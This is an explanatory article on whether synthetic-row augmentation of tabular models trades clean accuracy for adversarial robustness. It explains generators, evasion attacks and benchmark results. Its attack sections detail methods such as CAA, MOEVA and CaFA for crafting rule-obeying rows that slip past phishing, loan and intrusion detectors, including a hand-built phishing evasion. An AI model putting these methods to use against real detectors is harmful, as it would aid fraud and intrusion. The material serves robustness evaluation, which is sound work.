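# Data augmentation and adversarial robustness in tabular models: does better clean accuracy come at the cost of robustness?

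## What are tabular models, synthetic rows and adversarial robustness?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and named columns, with one row for each loan request, network connection or patient, and one column for each fact about it. A tabular model predicts something about a row from its columns, such as whether a borrower will repay. Data augmentation means adding synthetic or altered rows to the model's training data, usually to improve its predictions on ordinary new rows. Adversarial robustness is a separate property that describes how well predictions remain accurate when someone makes small changes to a row to cause a wrong answer.

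A bank or a security team may train a model on augmented data and then use it on people who have a reason to fool it. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, tested more than 200 neural networks for tabular data and found that augmentations which improve ordinary performance can hurt robustness. Whether that finding holds up and what might explain it depend on how researchers make synthetic rows and count errors.

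### Models for tables

For two decades the usual model for tabular data has been an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree splits rows into groups by a series of thresholds, such as income above 50,000 or more than five open accounts, and gives each final group a prediction. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard programs for it.

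Neural networks for tables turn each row into a list of numbers and pass it through layers of learned weights. Simonetto and colleagues tested five designs. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weights some columns more than others depending on the row. RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, which makes the network very sparse. STG selects columns with random gates, and VIME first trains an encoder to fill in masked values.

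The newest family is the pretrained tabular model, or tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL. The developers train one large network on millions of simulated tables. A user then gives the network a labelled table and new rows, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*). Many of the simulated tables come from structural causal models, which are made-up systems of cause and effect (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). These tables are also synthetic data, but they are used to train a general model rather than to add rows to a user's table.

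The ranking of these families has changed quickly. In June 2025, the benchmark *TabArena* (2025) still counted boosted trees among the strong contenders, with pretrained models excelling on smaller tables. By September 2026, pretrained models dominated the same leaderboard, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still led on very large tables. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested untuned models on up to 3,030 datasets, and an older version of TabPFN on only 1,815 of them, and found no dominant winner. All of these comparisons measure clean performance, meaning performance on unaltered real rows.

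### Why people add synthetic rows

One reason to generate synthetic rows is that real ones can be scarce. Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *TabDDPM*, note that tables are often small and that the internet has no huge supply of extra rows, as it does for images and text. They also cite privacy law. A hospital or bank that is not allowed to publish its customers' records can sometimes share synthetic ones instead. Augmentation differs from this use because it adds synthetic rows to the real ones rather than replacing them.

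The other big reason is rare classes. *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) gives fraud, medical diagnosis and machine faults as typical cases, where the rare rows are the ones that matter. One mammography dataset has 10,923 normal samples and 260 calcifications, so a model that labels everything normal is right 97.68% of the time but finds no calcifications. Adding examples of the rare class gives that class more weight in training.

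Some people augment even when they have neither problem, to see if the model improves. Simonetto and colleagues generated a hundred synthetic rows for every real one, even for a phishing dataset with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate URLs. During training, they paired each batch of real rows with an equal-sized batch of synthetic rows. They tested only on real rows.

### How a generator makes a row

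A generator is any procedure that produces synthetic rows, from a one-line formula to a large neural network. The simplest ones are easy to follow on a small table. Take two borrowers, A and B, who both defaulted:

| Row | Income (thousands) | Open accounts | Total accounts ever held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrower A | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Borrower B | 60 | 14 | 22 |
| SMOTE row, a quarter of the way from A to B | 45 | 8 | 13 |
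| CutMix row, A with B's open accounts | 40 | 14 | 10 |

SMOTE is the classic method for rare classes. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, describe it as follows. Take a row $x_i$ of the rare class. Find its nearest neighbours within that class (they used five) and pick one, $x_j$, at random. Draw a random fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and place the new row that far along the line from the first to the second:

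$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i)$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the new borrower's income is 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 45, and the two account columns are 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 8 and 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 13. The new row is labelled "default", like the two rows it was made from. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the number of open accounts would be 8.4, which would need to be rounded to a whole number. For columns that hold categories, such as "rents" or "owns", the SMOTE-NC variant uses the most common value among the neighbours.

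Chawla and colleagues argue that copying rare rows makes a decision tree's boxes around them ever tighter, while adding synthetic rows between them makes the boxes larger. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works that cite Chawla and colleagues' paper.

The text of the original paper describes one random fraction per row, but the pseudo-code draws a new fraction for every column. A single fraction puts the new row on the line between its parents, while separate fractions can put it anywhere in the box with its parents at opposite corners. Fractions of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1 would give our borrower 13.2 open accounts out of 11.2 ever held, which breaks the rule that open accounts cannot exceed the total. Intharah and colleagues define the method with one fraction per row, so the new row cannot break a rule of this kind when both parents obey it.

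CutMix comes from image recognition, where it pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Simonetto and colleagues adapted it to tables: they take two rows of the same class and build a new one with a random half of the features from each. Both rows have the same label, so the labels don't need mixing. Half of three columns is one or two, so suppose the new row takes one value from B. If that value is B's total accounts, the result is (40, 6, 22), an ordinary borrower. If it is B's open accounts, the result is the last row of the table, with 14 open accounts out of 10 ever held. A CutMix row can therefore be impossible even though each of its values comes from a real row.

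CTGAN, by contrast, is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (2019), Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues designed it for tables. CTGAN makes rows in these steps:

1. Encode the numbers. Many columns have several peaks, so the program fits a mixture of bell curves to each one. It then records a value as the peak it belongs to and its offset from that peak, divided by four standard deviations. If one peak of income sits at 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an income of 50 becomes "first peak, +0.5".
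2. Choose a condition. The program picks a categorical column at random and then a category in it, with probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. In a table with 9,900 repaid loans and 100 defaults, this raises the share of defaults from 1% to about a third.
3. Generate. The first network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers and the condition into a complete row. A penalty pushes it to respect the condition.
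4. Compare. The second network, the critic or discriminator, scores packs of ten rows, real or synthetic, that meet the same kind of condition. The gap between its scores for real and for synthetic packs estimates how far apart the two distributions are. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap and the generator to close it.

After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the generator turns new random numbers into new rows. When Xu and colleagues removed the conditioning and the special sampling of categories, performance on real classification tables fell by 36.5 percentage points.

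The same paper introduced TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables. One network, the encoder, compresses a row $r$ into a probability distribution over a code $z$ of 128 numbers. A second, the decoder, turns a code drawn from that distribution back into a row. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid r)}\big[\log p(r \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

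where $q$ is the encoder and $p$ the decoder. The left term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. So to make a new row, one draws a code from a standard bell curve and decodes it.

Neither TVAE nor CTGAN copies a table perfectly. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic rows alone and tested them on real ones. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.743 after training on real data, 0.519 with TVAE and 0.469 with CTGAN. This test is harder than augmentation, which keeps the real rows, but it gives an idea of how much these generators lose.

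Diffusion models now produce the most realistic rows, or close to it. Kotelnikov and colleagues' TabDDPM gradually turns a row into noise over many steps. Each step adds a little Gaussian noise to the numeric columns and, with a small probability, redraws each category at random. If that probability is 0.1 and there are four possible categories, a category stays the same in one step with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, since a redraw can return the same category. A network learns to reverse the process step by step, and running it on pure noise yields a new row of a chosen class. TabSyn runs the same process on a compressed representation of the row, and TabDiff learns a noise schedule for each column. d'Hondt and colleagues count both among the strongest generators, though both need thousands of passes over the training data. A pretrained model can also generate rows by predicting one column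 after another.

Simonetto and colleagues used CutMix, TVAE, three generative adversarial networks (CTGAN, WGAN and TableGAN) and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of the dependencies between columns. They did not test SMOTE, the most popular method, or diffusion models, the most realistic, so the best direct evidence on augmentation and robustness covers neither.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack takes place at prediction time, after training has ended. Write $x$ for a row, as a list of numbers, $y$ for its true label and $h(x)$ for the label that the model predicts, and suppose that the model is right, so $h(x) = y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

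$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in \Omega, \qquad h(x + \delta) \ne y$$

The first condition is that the change may be no larger than the budget, $\varepsilon$. Simonetto and colleagues measure its size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, with a standard budget of 0.5. A full attack budget also limits how much computation the attacker may use.

The set $\Omega$ contains the rows that obey the domain constraints, which are rules that every possible row satisfies. For example, a hostname is never longer than the URL that contains it, and a URL that contains "http" also contains a slash. Simonetto and colleagues list 14 such rules for their phishing data and 360 for network traffic, including a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. A program that checks incoming rows would catch a row outside $\Omega$, so producing one does not help the attacker. Researchers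 usually also limit which fields the attacker can change. A borrower, for example, cannot edit the fields that the lender fills in.

The definition assumes that the true label stays the same when the input changes. This is clearly right for a phishing page whose address gets slightly longer, but it is more of a convention for loans, since a borrower who actually closes two accounts may be a slightly better risk.

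Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score of 0.46 − 0.005 × income + 0.05 × open accounts and rejects anyone above 0.5. Borrower A scores 0.46 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.56 and is rejected. Closing one account lowers the score to 0.51, which is still too high. Closing two lowers it to 0.46, and the model approves the loan. In raw units that is a change of size 2, and the new row, with 4 open accounts out of 10, is possible. No change of size 1 is enough, even one that combines income and accounts in the best proportion. The model is therefore robust on this row for $\varepsilon = 1$ but not for $\varepsilon = 2$.

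Robustness to random noise is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness. It concerns the usual effect of adding a random $\delta$ to $x$, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. If the three columns of the loan table are treated as continuous and the constraints are ignored, about one in five random changes of size 2 would flip borrower A's rejection. If the table also had 97 columns that do not affect the score, fewer than one in a billion random changes of that size would flip it, because almost all of the noise would fall on those columns. The attacker would still need to close only two accounts, so a model can pass any realistic test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

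Under distribution shift, the test rows come from a different source than the training rows. Prior Labs lists a new hospital, a new country and a later date as examples. These rows may differ a lot from the training data, but nobody chose them to make this particular model fail, so good results on them are not evidence that the model will withstand an attack.

### Counting errors

Attackers normally care about one class. In the datasets of Simonetto and colleagues this attacked class consists of phishing URLs, botnet traffic, malware, loan requests that deserve rejection or patients who will not survive. Treat it as the positive class, and take 1,000 test URLs, of which 100 are phishing:

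| | Predicted phishing | Predicted legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actually phishing | 80 | 20 |
| Actually legitimate | 40 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all rows that the model gets right, here 940 of 1,000, or 0.94. Recall is the share of the attacked class that it catches, 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 80 of 120, or 0.67. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) draws on all four cells. With TP for true positives (80), TN for true negatives (860), FP for false positives (40) and FN for false negatives (20),

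$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{68{,}000}{97{,}488} \approx 0.70$$

A perfect model gets 1, and a model that gives every row the same label gets 0 by convention.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, can't be calculated from the table alone because it depends on the model's scores. It is the probability that a random positive row scores above a random negative one. If two phishing URLs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the phishing URL scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, the score above which a row counts as phishing. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 in this example doubles recall from one half to one but doesn't change AUC.

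Robust recall is the share of attacked-class rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Many papers call it robust accuracy. If a model catches 80 of 100 phishing URLs, the attacker only needs to alter those 80, because the model already misses the other 20. If the attack succeeds on 50 of them, the model still catches 30, and robust recall is 0.30. An attack that produces an impossible row counts as a failed attack. Robust recall cannot exceed recall, but it can be far lower. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, one TabTransformer fell from 93.6% to 8.9% on phishing URLs.

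Robust recall can also be misleading. A collapsed model that labels every URL as phishing has a recall of 1, and no attack can change that, so its robust recall is also 1. But its precision is 0.10 and its MCC is 0, so robust recall means little unless precision or MCC is reported with it.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, a measure of error, on unattacked rows. With equal batches of real rows (distribution $P$) and synthetic rows (distribution $G$), the objective is

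$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

This formula has no term for the worst row near $x$, so augmentation affects robustness only indirectly, through where the synthetic rows happen to fall and what the model learns from them.

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the objective. For a single source of rows $D$, real or mixed, it reads

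$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; x+\delta\in\Omega} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the strongest attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce its loss under that attack. In practice, for each batch, the training program attacks the current model and then updates the weights on the altered rows with their original labels. The true maximum is usually too hard to find, so the program uses the result of a fast attack, sometimes without enforcing the constraints. When Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with synthetic data, they attacked a random half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones, so the generator also determined the starting points for some of the attacks.

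## How is a tabular model attacked, and how is its robustness scored?

Most evasion attacks are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image recognition. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the image back within the budget if the change exceeds it. This repeats until the model makes a mistake or the attack reaches its step limit.

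The loan model from the previous section scores borrower A at 0.56 and rejects anyone above 0.5. The gradient directly gives the smallest change that lowers A's score to 0.50, which is to add 0.12 to A's income and close 1.19 accounts. That would leave A with 4.81 open accounts, but the number of accounts must be whole. Rounding to 5 raises the score to 0.509, so the model rejects the loan again.

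### Why image attacks fail on tables

An attacker can change any pixel, and almost any combination of pixel values is still a picture. Neither is true of a table. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules that a row must obey into four types:

- **Immutability.** Some columns are out of the attacker's reach. In the Lending Club loan data, the lender controls 19 features. In the botnet data, only 432 of 756 features can change.
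- **Boundaries.** Each column has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- **Type.** Counts are whole numbers, and a category is one thing or another. Neural networks usually receive a category as a group of columns with a 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. A gradient step can turn that into 0.7 of "rents" and 0.2 of "owns", which describes nobody.
- **Relations.** Columns depend on each other. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

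Relations between columns are the hardest to handle, because a step that is valid for each column separately can still break them. An earlier attack, CPGD, added a penalty for broken rules to the loss that PGD maximizes. It had little effect, lowering a TabTransformer's recall on phishing URLs only from 93.6% to 91.9%. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD was weak because its step sizes followed a fixed schedule regardless of progress, and because it never checked the rules between steps, so it could get stuck among impossible rows.

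### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Their replacement, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs two attacks one after the other. The fast one, CAPGD, follows the gradient:

1. It starts once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case the original sits in a bad spot.
2. It rates a row by $L'(x) = L(x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$, the model's loss minus a penalty for each rule $\omega_i$. The penalty is zero if the row obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far off it is. A row with 14 open accounts out of 10 ever held is off by 4.
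3. It takes a step that raises $L'$, mixes in some of the previous step (momentum), and pulls the row back inside the budget.
4. It repairs the row. Where a rule fixes one column as a formula of others, such as a total, the program recalculates that column. Inequalities get no such repair and depend on the penalty.
5. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised $L'$, or if the best value has stalled since the last checkpoint and the step size did not shrink there.

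CAA then passes the rows that survive to MOEVA, a genetic search. For each row, MOEVA keeps a population of altered copies, and combines and mutates them to make new ones. It minimises the model's probability for the true class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken rules (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025). In the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, MOEVA makes 100 new copies in each of 100 generations and keeps 200. It needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

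The order saves time. Against the TabTransformer trained on the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues measured 75 seconds for MOEVA alone and 17 for CAA. Each attack also succeeds on some rows where the other fails. On the loan data, CAPGD cut VIME's recall to 2.6%, while MOEVA cut it only to 24.1%. On the botnet data, CAPGD failed completely against all five networks, but MOEVA took TabNet from 96.1% to zero.

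### How much the attack matters

Robust recall, as defined in the previous section, covers only the attacked class and counts an impossible row as a failed attack. Under these rules, any weakness in the attack makes the model look more robust. Robust recall is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but never raise.

Here is how far that bound moves for one network, the TabTransformer trained on phishing URLs without synthetic rows:

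| Attack | Method | Handles relations between columns | Robust recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 0.936 |
| LowProFool | gradient | no | 0.936 |
| BF* | search | no | 0.932 |
| CPGD | gradient | yes | 0.919 |
| The benchmark's attack, ignoring constraints | gradient and search | no | 0.825 |
| MOEVA | genetic search | yes | 0.182 |
| CAPGD | gradient | yes | 0.109 |
| CAA | gradient, then genetic search | yes | 0.089 |

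With LowProFool one would call this model perfectly robust. With CAA it is close to useless against an attacker.

The figure of 0.825 mainly reflects how often an attack that ignores the constraints produces rows that break the rules of URLs. Such an attack has more rows to choose from, so it probably fools the model more easily. But most of the rows that fool the model are impossible, and those count as failed attacks under the scoring rules.

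The same thing happens on other data. On the loan data, the unconstrained attack left the recall of all five standard networks unchanged, while the constrained attack reduced four of them to 0.079 or lower. On botnet traffic, TabNet scored 0.961 against the unconstrained attack and 0.000 against the constrained one. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two scores are unrelated under standard training. That is a little too strong, because the correlation across their standard models was 0.15 for loans but 0.62 for intensive-care patients. Still, the unconstrained attack can give the wrong answer about which of two models is more robust. For the RLN network on phishing URLs, adding CutMix rows appears to help against the unconstrained attack (from 0.901 to 0.926) and to hurt slightly against the constrained one (from 0.108 to 0.086).

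A model's robustness score also depends on how much computation the attack uses. On botnet traffic, RLN kept a recall of 0.940 against MOEVA with the usual 100 generations. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the generations, its recall fell below 0.4, and with 1,000 generations it fell to zero. VIME's recall started lower and fell in the same way. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even at 1,000 generations, which is much better evidence of their robustness than their scores at 100.

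### Attacks that learn the rules from data

CAA needs someone to write down the constraints. CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts them from the training rows with a database tool called FastADC. The tool looks for denial constraints, which are sets of conditions that are never, or almost never, all true at once. In a bank's marketing data, for instance, a client the bank had never contacted before can't have a known result from an earlier campaign.

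CaFA then attacks in three stages. First, a version of PGD takes steps in proportion to each column's range, rounds whole-number columns and switches categorical columns from one valid category to another. Second, a routine repeats this attack, each time freezing the column that contributed least, so that fewer columns change. Finally, a logic solver adjusts a few columns until the row satisfies the mined rules.

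Mined rules are only approximately right. On the bank data, the 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose caught 75.1% of the rows they had broken on purpose, but also rejected 11.7% of real test rows. A set of 3.5 million rules caught every broken row but rejected 85.6% of the real ones. So "feasible" has a looser meaning in CaFA's results than in CAA's, where the researchers wrote the rules themselves. The scores also have different denominators. CaFA's feasible success rate is a share of all test rows, including legitimate pages that the attack gets the model to label as phishing, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give a number comparable to robust recall.

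Of the evaluations here, only CaFA's included an attempt to build the altered objects. It started with 11 real phishing pages that the model had detected, and their HTML and addresses were edited by hand to match the attack's output. Six of the 11 (about 55%) then got past the model and looked the same as before. In this tiny sample, adding the mined rules did no better than simply changing few columns, because the rules lacked the finer dependencies between types of link.

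It is unclear whether CaFA or CAA is the stronger attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA beat MOEVA alone on tables of 10 to 13 columns, but they did not test it against the full CAA combination. Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out, saying it can't handle datasets with many constraints. Their datasets have only 9 to 31 written constraints, so the number of columns (28 to 186) seems a likelier obstacle, because FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions it can combine. CaFA is still used on small tables. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) chose it as their tabular attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*.

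### Would anyone notice, and what if the model is a black box?

An altered row can obey every rule and still look strange to a fraud analyst, so *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) rates attacks on imperceptibility as well as success. It runs five attacks against four models on eleven datasets and measures proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. Together, these metrics describe how close the altered row stays to the original, how few columns change, and how well the new row fits the distribution of the data. An attack that fools the model on 90% of rows by producing extreme outliers would have a high success rate but score poorly on imperceptibility. However, the benchmark compares attacks, and a defender who wants to know how robust one model is needs the strongest attack rather than the one that is least perceptible on average.

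AURORA, a tool by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, is aimed at people who have a finished model and can only query it. Four of its five attacks need no gradients, and it handles more than two classes. It reports one number from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{targeted success} + \text{changed predictions} + \text{loss of accuracy}}{3}$$

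All three terms are percentages. AURORA gives less weight to targeted successes and changed predictions when the altered rows are far from the originals, and it adds extra distance for invalid categories. It reports a standard score, averaged over all attacks, and a worst-case score that uses the best attack for each goal.

Silva and colleagues scored a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from four columns. With attacks adapted to tables, the standard score was 65 ("robust") and the worst-case score was 13 ("not robust"). One attack, A2PM, changed 89.2% of predictions in under a fifth of a second. The worst-case score comes directly from A2PM's results: 100 − (84.5 + 89.2 + 88.6)/3 ≈ 13. The standard score is hard to defend as a measure of security because its average includes an attack that failed on every row, which raises the score without making the model any safer.

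With the original image attacks the scores were 83 and 73, so AURORA shows the same effect as the phishing table, on a different kind of model. One of these attacks changed 81.8% of predictions by writing values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. The discount reduced that 81.8% to 0.12%. Almost all of the remaining gap between 73 and 100 comes from the loss of accuracy, which AURORA does not discount, so impossible rows still lower the score. If invalid rows counted as failed attacks, the score would be close to 100.

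AURORA's definition of a realistic row is also loose. It checks types but leaves relations between columns to future work. Its distance threshold allows 2 points for each categorical column, the distance added by switching a category. In the intrusion data, these allowances make up 4 of the threshold's roughly 4.03 points, so a connection with a new protocol and a new state gets full weight as a realistic variant of the old one.

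### How should one measure the size of a change?

For pictures, a small L2 or L-infinity norm (the largest change to any single pixel) roughly means that people can't see the difference. Tables have no such anchor. Suppose that in the loan data income ranges over 200 thousand and open accounts over 20, and compare three ways for borrower A to reach a score of 0.50 or lower:

| Change | L2, raw units | L2, as share of range | L-infinity, as share of range | Columns changed |
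| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close two accounts | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Earn 12 thousand more | 12.00 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 1 |
| Close one account and earn 2 thousand more | 2.24 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 2 |

In raw units, closing two accounts is the smallest change. The mixed change is the smallest when each column is scaled by its range, but the largest when measured by the number of columns changed. None of these measures reflects how hard each change is to make. Closing an account takes a phone call, while raising income by 12 thousand may take years or require lying on the form.

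Ben-Tov and colleagues object that plain L2 and L-infinity distances let an attacker alter many columns at once and ignore differences in scale between columns. Counting the changed columns instead allows a change of any size in each one. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore limit the change in each ordered column to a thirtieth of its range, and their attack then reduces the number of columns it changes. Other researchers assign each change a monetary cost, which is closest to what an attacker cares about, but someone has to set those costs by hand for every dataset.

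Simonetto and colleagues defend L2 by arguing that nobody has tested the alternatives against human judgement or against each other, so there is no clear reason to prefer one. That describes the field fairly, but it supports reporting several measures as much as it supports choosing L2. The choice affects which attacks are allowed. If columns run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move one column by half its range but can't flip a yes-or-no column, which is a change of 1. Under CaFA's limit, the attacker can make the flip but not the large move. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model that is robust under one measure can be weak under the other.

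Even with a single measure, the size of the attack budget can reverse a comparison. On phishing URLs at the standard budget of 0.5, TabNet with adversarial training had a robust recall of 0.918 without synthetic rows and 0.899 in its best version with them. At a budget of 5, robust recall fell to zero without synthetic rows but stayed above 0.40 with them.

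## Does augmentation that raises clean performance lower robustness?

Augmentation that raises clean performance sometimes lowers robustness, but not as a rule. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) reports that some networks performed better on clean data but became easier to attack after training on synthetic data, while others improved in both respects. Measured by AUC or MCC, most of the augmented networks did not improve on clean data.

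### What the benchmark compares

Simonetto and colleagues chose five public datasets with known rules between their columns:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Attacked class | Share of rows in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 198,128 | 756 | botnet connections | 0.7% |
| Loans (LCLD) | 1,220,092 | 28 | loans the borrower did not repay | 20% |
| Phishing (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | phishing URLs | 50% |
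| Intensive care (WIDS) | 91,713 | 186 | patients who died | 9% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | malicious programs | about half |

For each dataset, they trained each of the five network designs on real rows alone and with each of the six augmentations. They did this with both standard training and adversarial training, which gives quite different results and is covered in a later section. They published no GOGGLE results for botnet traffic. They left malware out of the augmentation tests because the attack barely worked there, lowering TabNet's recall from 99% to 97% in the worst case. The malware models may be strong, or the attack may work poorly on 24,222 linked columns. That leaves 135 networks with standard training, 20 trained on real rows alone and 115 on real and synthetic rows.

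Simonetto and colleagues report averages over five seeds. Each network's clean recall is the same across all five to three decimals, so the seeds apparently changed only the attack, and each result describes one trained network. A second training run on the same data might change robust recall by an unknown amount. This uncertainty affects every comparison below, especially those with small differences.

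Here is each network's recall before and after the attack, without any synthetic rows:

| | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic | 0.953 → 0.953 | 0.978 → 0.940 | 0.951 → 0.408 | 0.953 → 0.953 | 0.961 → 0.000 |
| Loans | 0.695 → 0.079 | 0.683 → 0.000 | 0.670 → 0.024 | 0.664 → 0.536 | 0.674 → 0.004 |
| Phishing | 0.936 → 0.089 | 0.944 → 0.108 | 0.925 → 0.495 | 0.933 → 0.580 | 0.934 → 0.110 |
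| Intensive care | 0.755 → 0.459 | 0.775 → 0.609 | 0.723 → 0.503 | 0.776 → 0.638 | 0.797 → 0.053 |

Even without synthetic data, the five networks perform similarly on clean data but very differently under attack. TabNet has the highest AUC on three of the four datasets but loses nearly all its recall under attack on all four. STG has the lowest AUC on the loan and phishing datasets and is the most robust on both. Djilani and colleagues, who used the same attack and share an author with the benchmark, also found STG the most robust of these designs and TabNet the least.

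STG's baseline robust recall on intensive-care data is uncertain in this table, because Simonetto and colleagues give 50.3% in their main results and 63.8% in their appendix. The higher figure is probably right, since 50.3% is also VIME's result in the neighbouring column and looks like a copying slip. Five of the six augmentations made STG less robust if the baseline is 63.8%, but only two did if it is 50.3%.

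### Clean recall does not predict robust recall

For each dataset, Simonetto and colleagues calculated the correlation between clean and robust recall across the standard-trained models. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

| Dataset | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Loans | 0.15 | 0.39 |
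| Phishing | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Intensive care | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no relation. None of the four p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. If better clean performance generally came with lower robustness, the correlations should be clearly negative, but all four are slightly positive. With about 30 models per dataset, though, a correlation has to be more than roughly 0.35 from zero to be significant, so these results don't rule out a modest relation in either direction.

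The coefficients also depend on which failed networks one includes. For loans, the published results give the reported correlation of 0.15 if one drops the two TabNets with an MCC of exactly 0, and 0.21 if one keeps them. Four more augmented TabNets caught under 3% of the bad loans, and dropping them as well changes the correlation to −0.14. The loan correlation is therefore weak evidence, since its sign depends on those four failed models.

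A bigger problem is that each correlation pools five network designs. It measures whether the models with high recall are also the robust ones, and it mostly reflects the differences between STG and TabNet. Someone who has already chosen a network wants to know how its robustness changes when its recall changes. One can calculate this from the same results, which include seven versions of each network per dataset. For STG, the correlation between clean and robust recall is 0.91 on loans and 0.99 on intensive-care data. For TabTransformer on intensive-care data, it is 0.01.

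STG's recall varied widely on the intensive-care data, from 0.567 with CutMix to 0.878 with CTGAN, and its robust recall rose and fell with it. TabTransformer's recall stayed between 0.710 and 0.786, while its robust recall varied for other reasons. "No relation" is therefore a fair description of the pooled data, but it hides that recall and robust recall are closely related for STG and unrelated for TabTransformer.

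### Cases of harm and help

A few good examples are enough to support the claim that augmentations that improve clean performance *can* hurt robustness. The table below lists four candidate examples, followed by three cases in which robustness improved along with at least one clean measure.

| Network, data and augmentation | AUC | MCC | Recall | Robust recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLN, botnet, TableGAN | 0.991 → 0.992 | 0.894 → 0.926 | 0.978 → 0.975 | 0.940 → 0.814 |
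| VIME, botnet, WGAN | 0.987 → 0.977 | 0.974 → 0.976 | 0.951 → 0.953 | 0.408 → 0.229 |
| VIME, botnet, CutMix | 0.987 → 0.991 | 0.974 → 0.974 | 0.951 → 0.951 | 0.408 → 0.350 |
| TabTransformer, intensive care, GOGGLE | 0.874 → 0.873 | 0.383 → 0.392 | 0.755 → 0.786 | 0.459 → 0.383 |
| RLN, botnet, WGAN | 0.991 → 0.991 | 0.894 → 0.925 | 0.978 → 0.966 | 0.940 → 0.950 |
| TabNet, botnet, TableGAN | 0.996 → 0.980 | 0.959 → 0.967 | 0.961 → 0.953 | 0.000 → 0.953 |
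| RLN, intensive care, TVAE | 0.869 → 0.868 | 0.376 → 0.367 | 0.775 → 0.802 | 0.609 → 0.621 |

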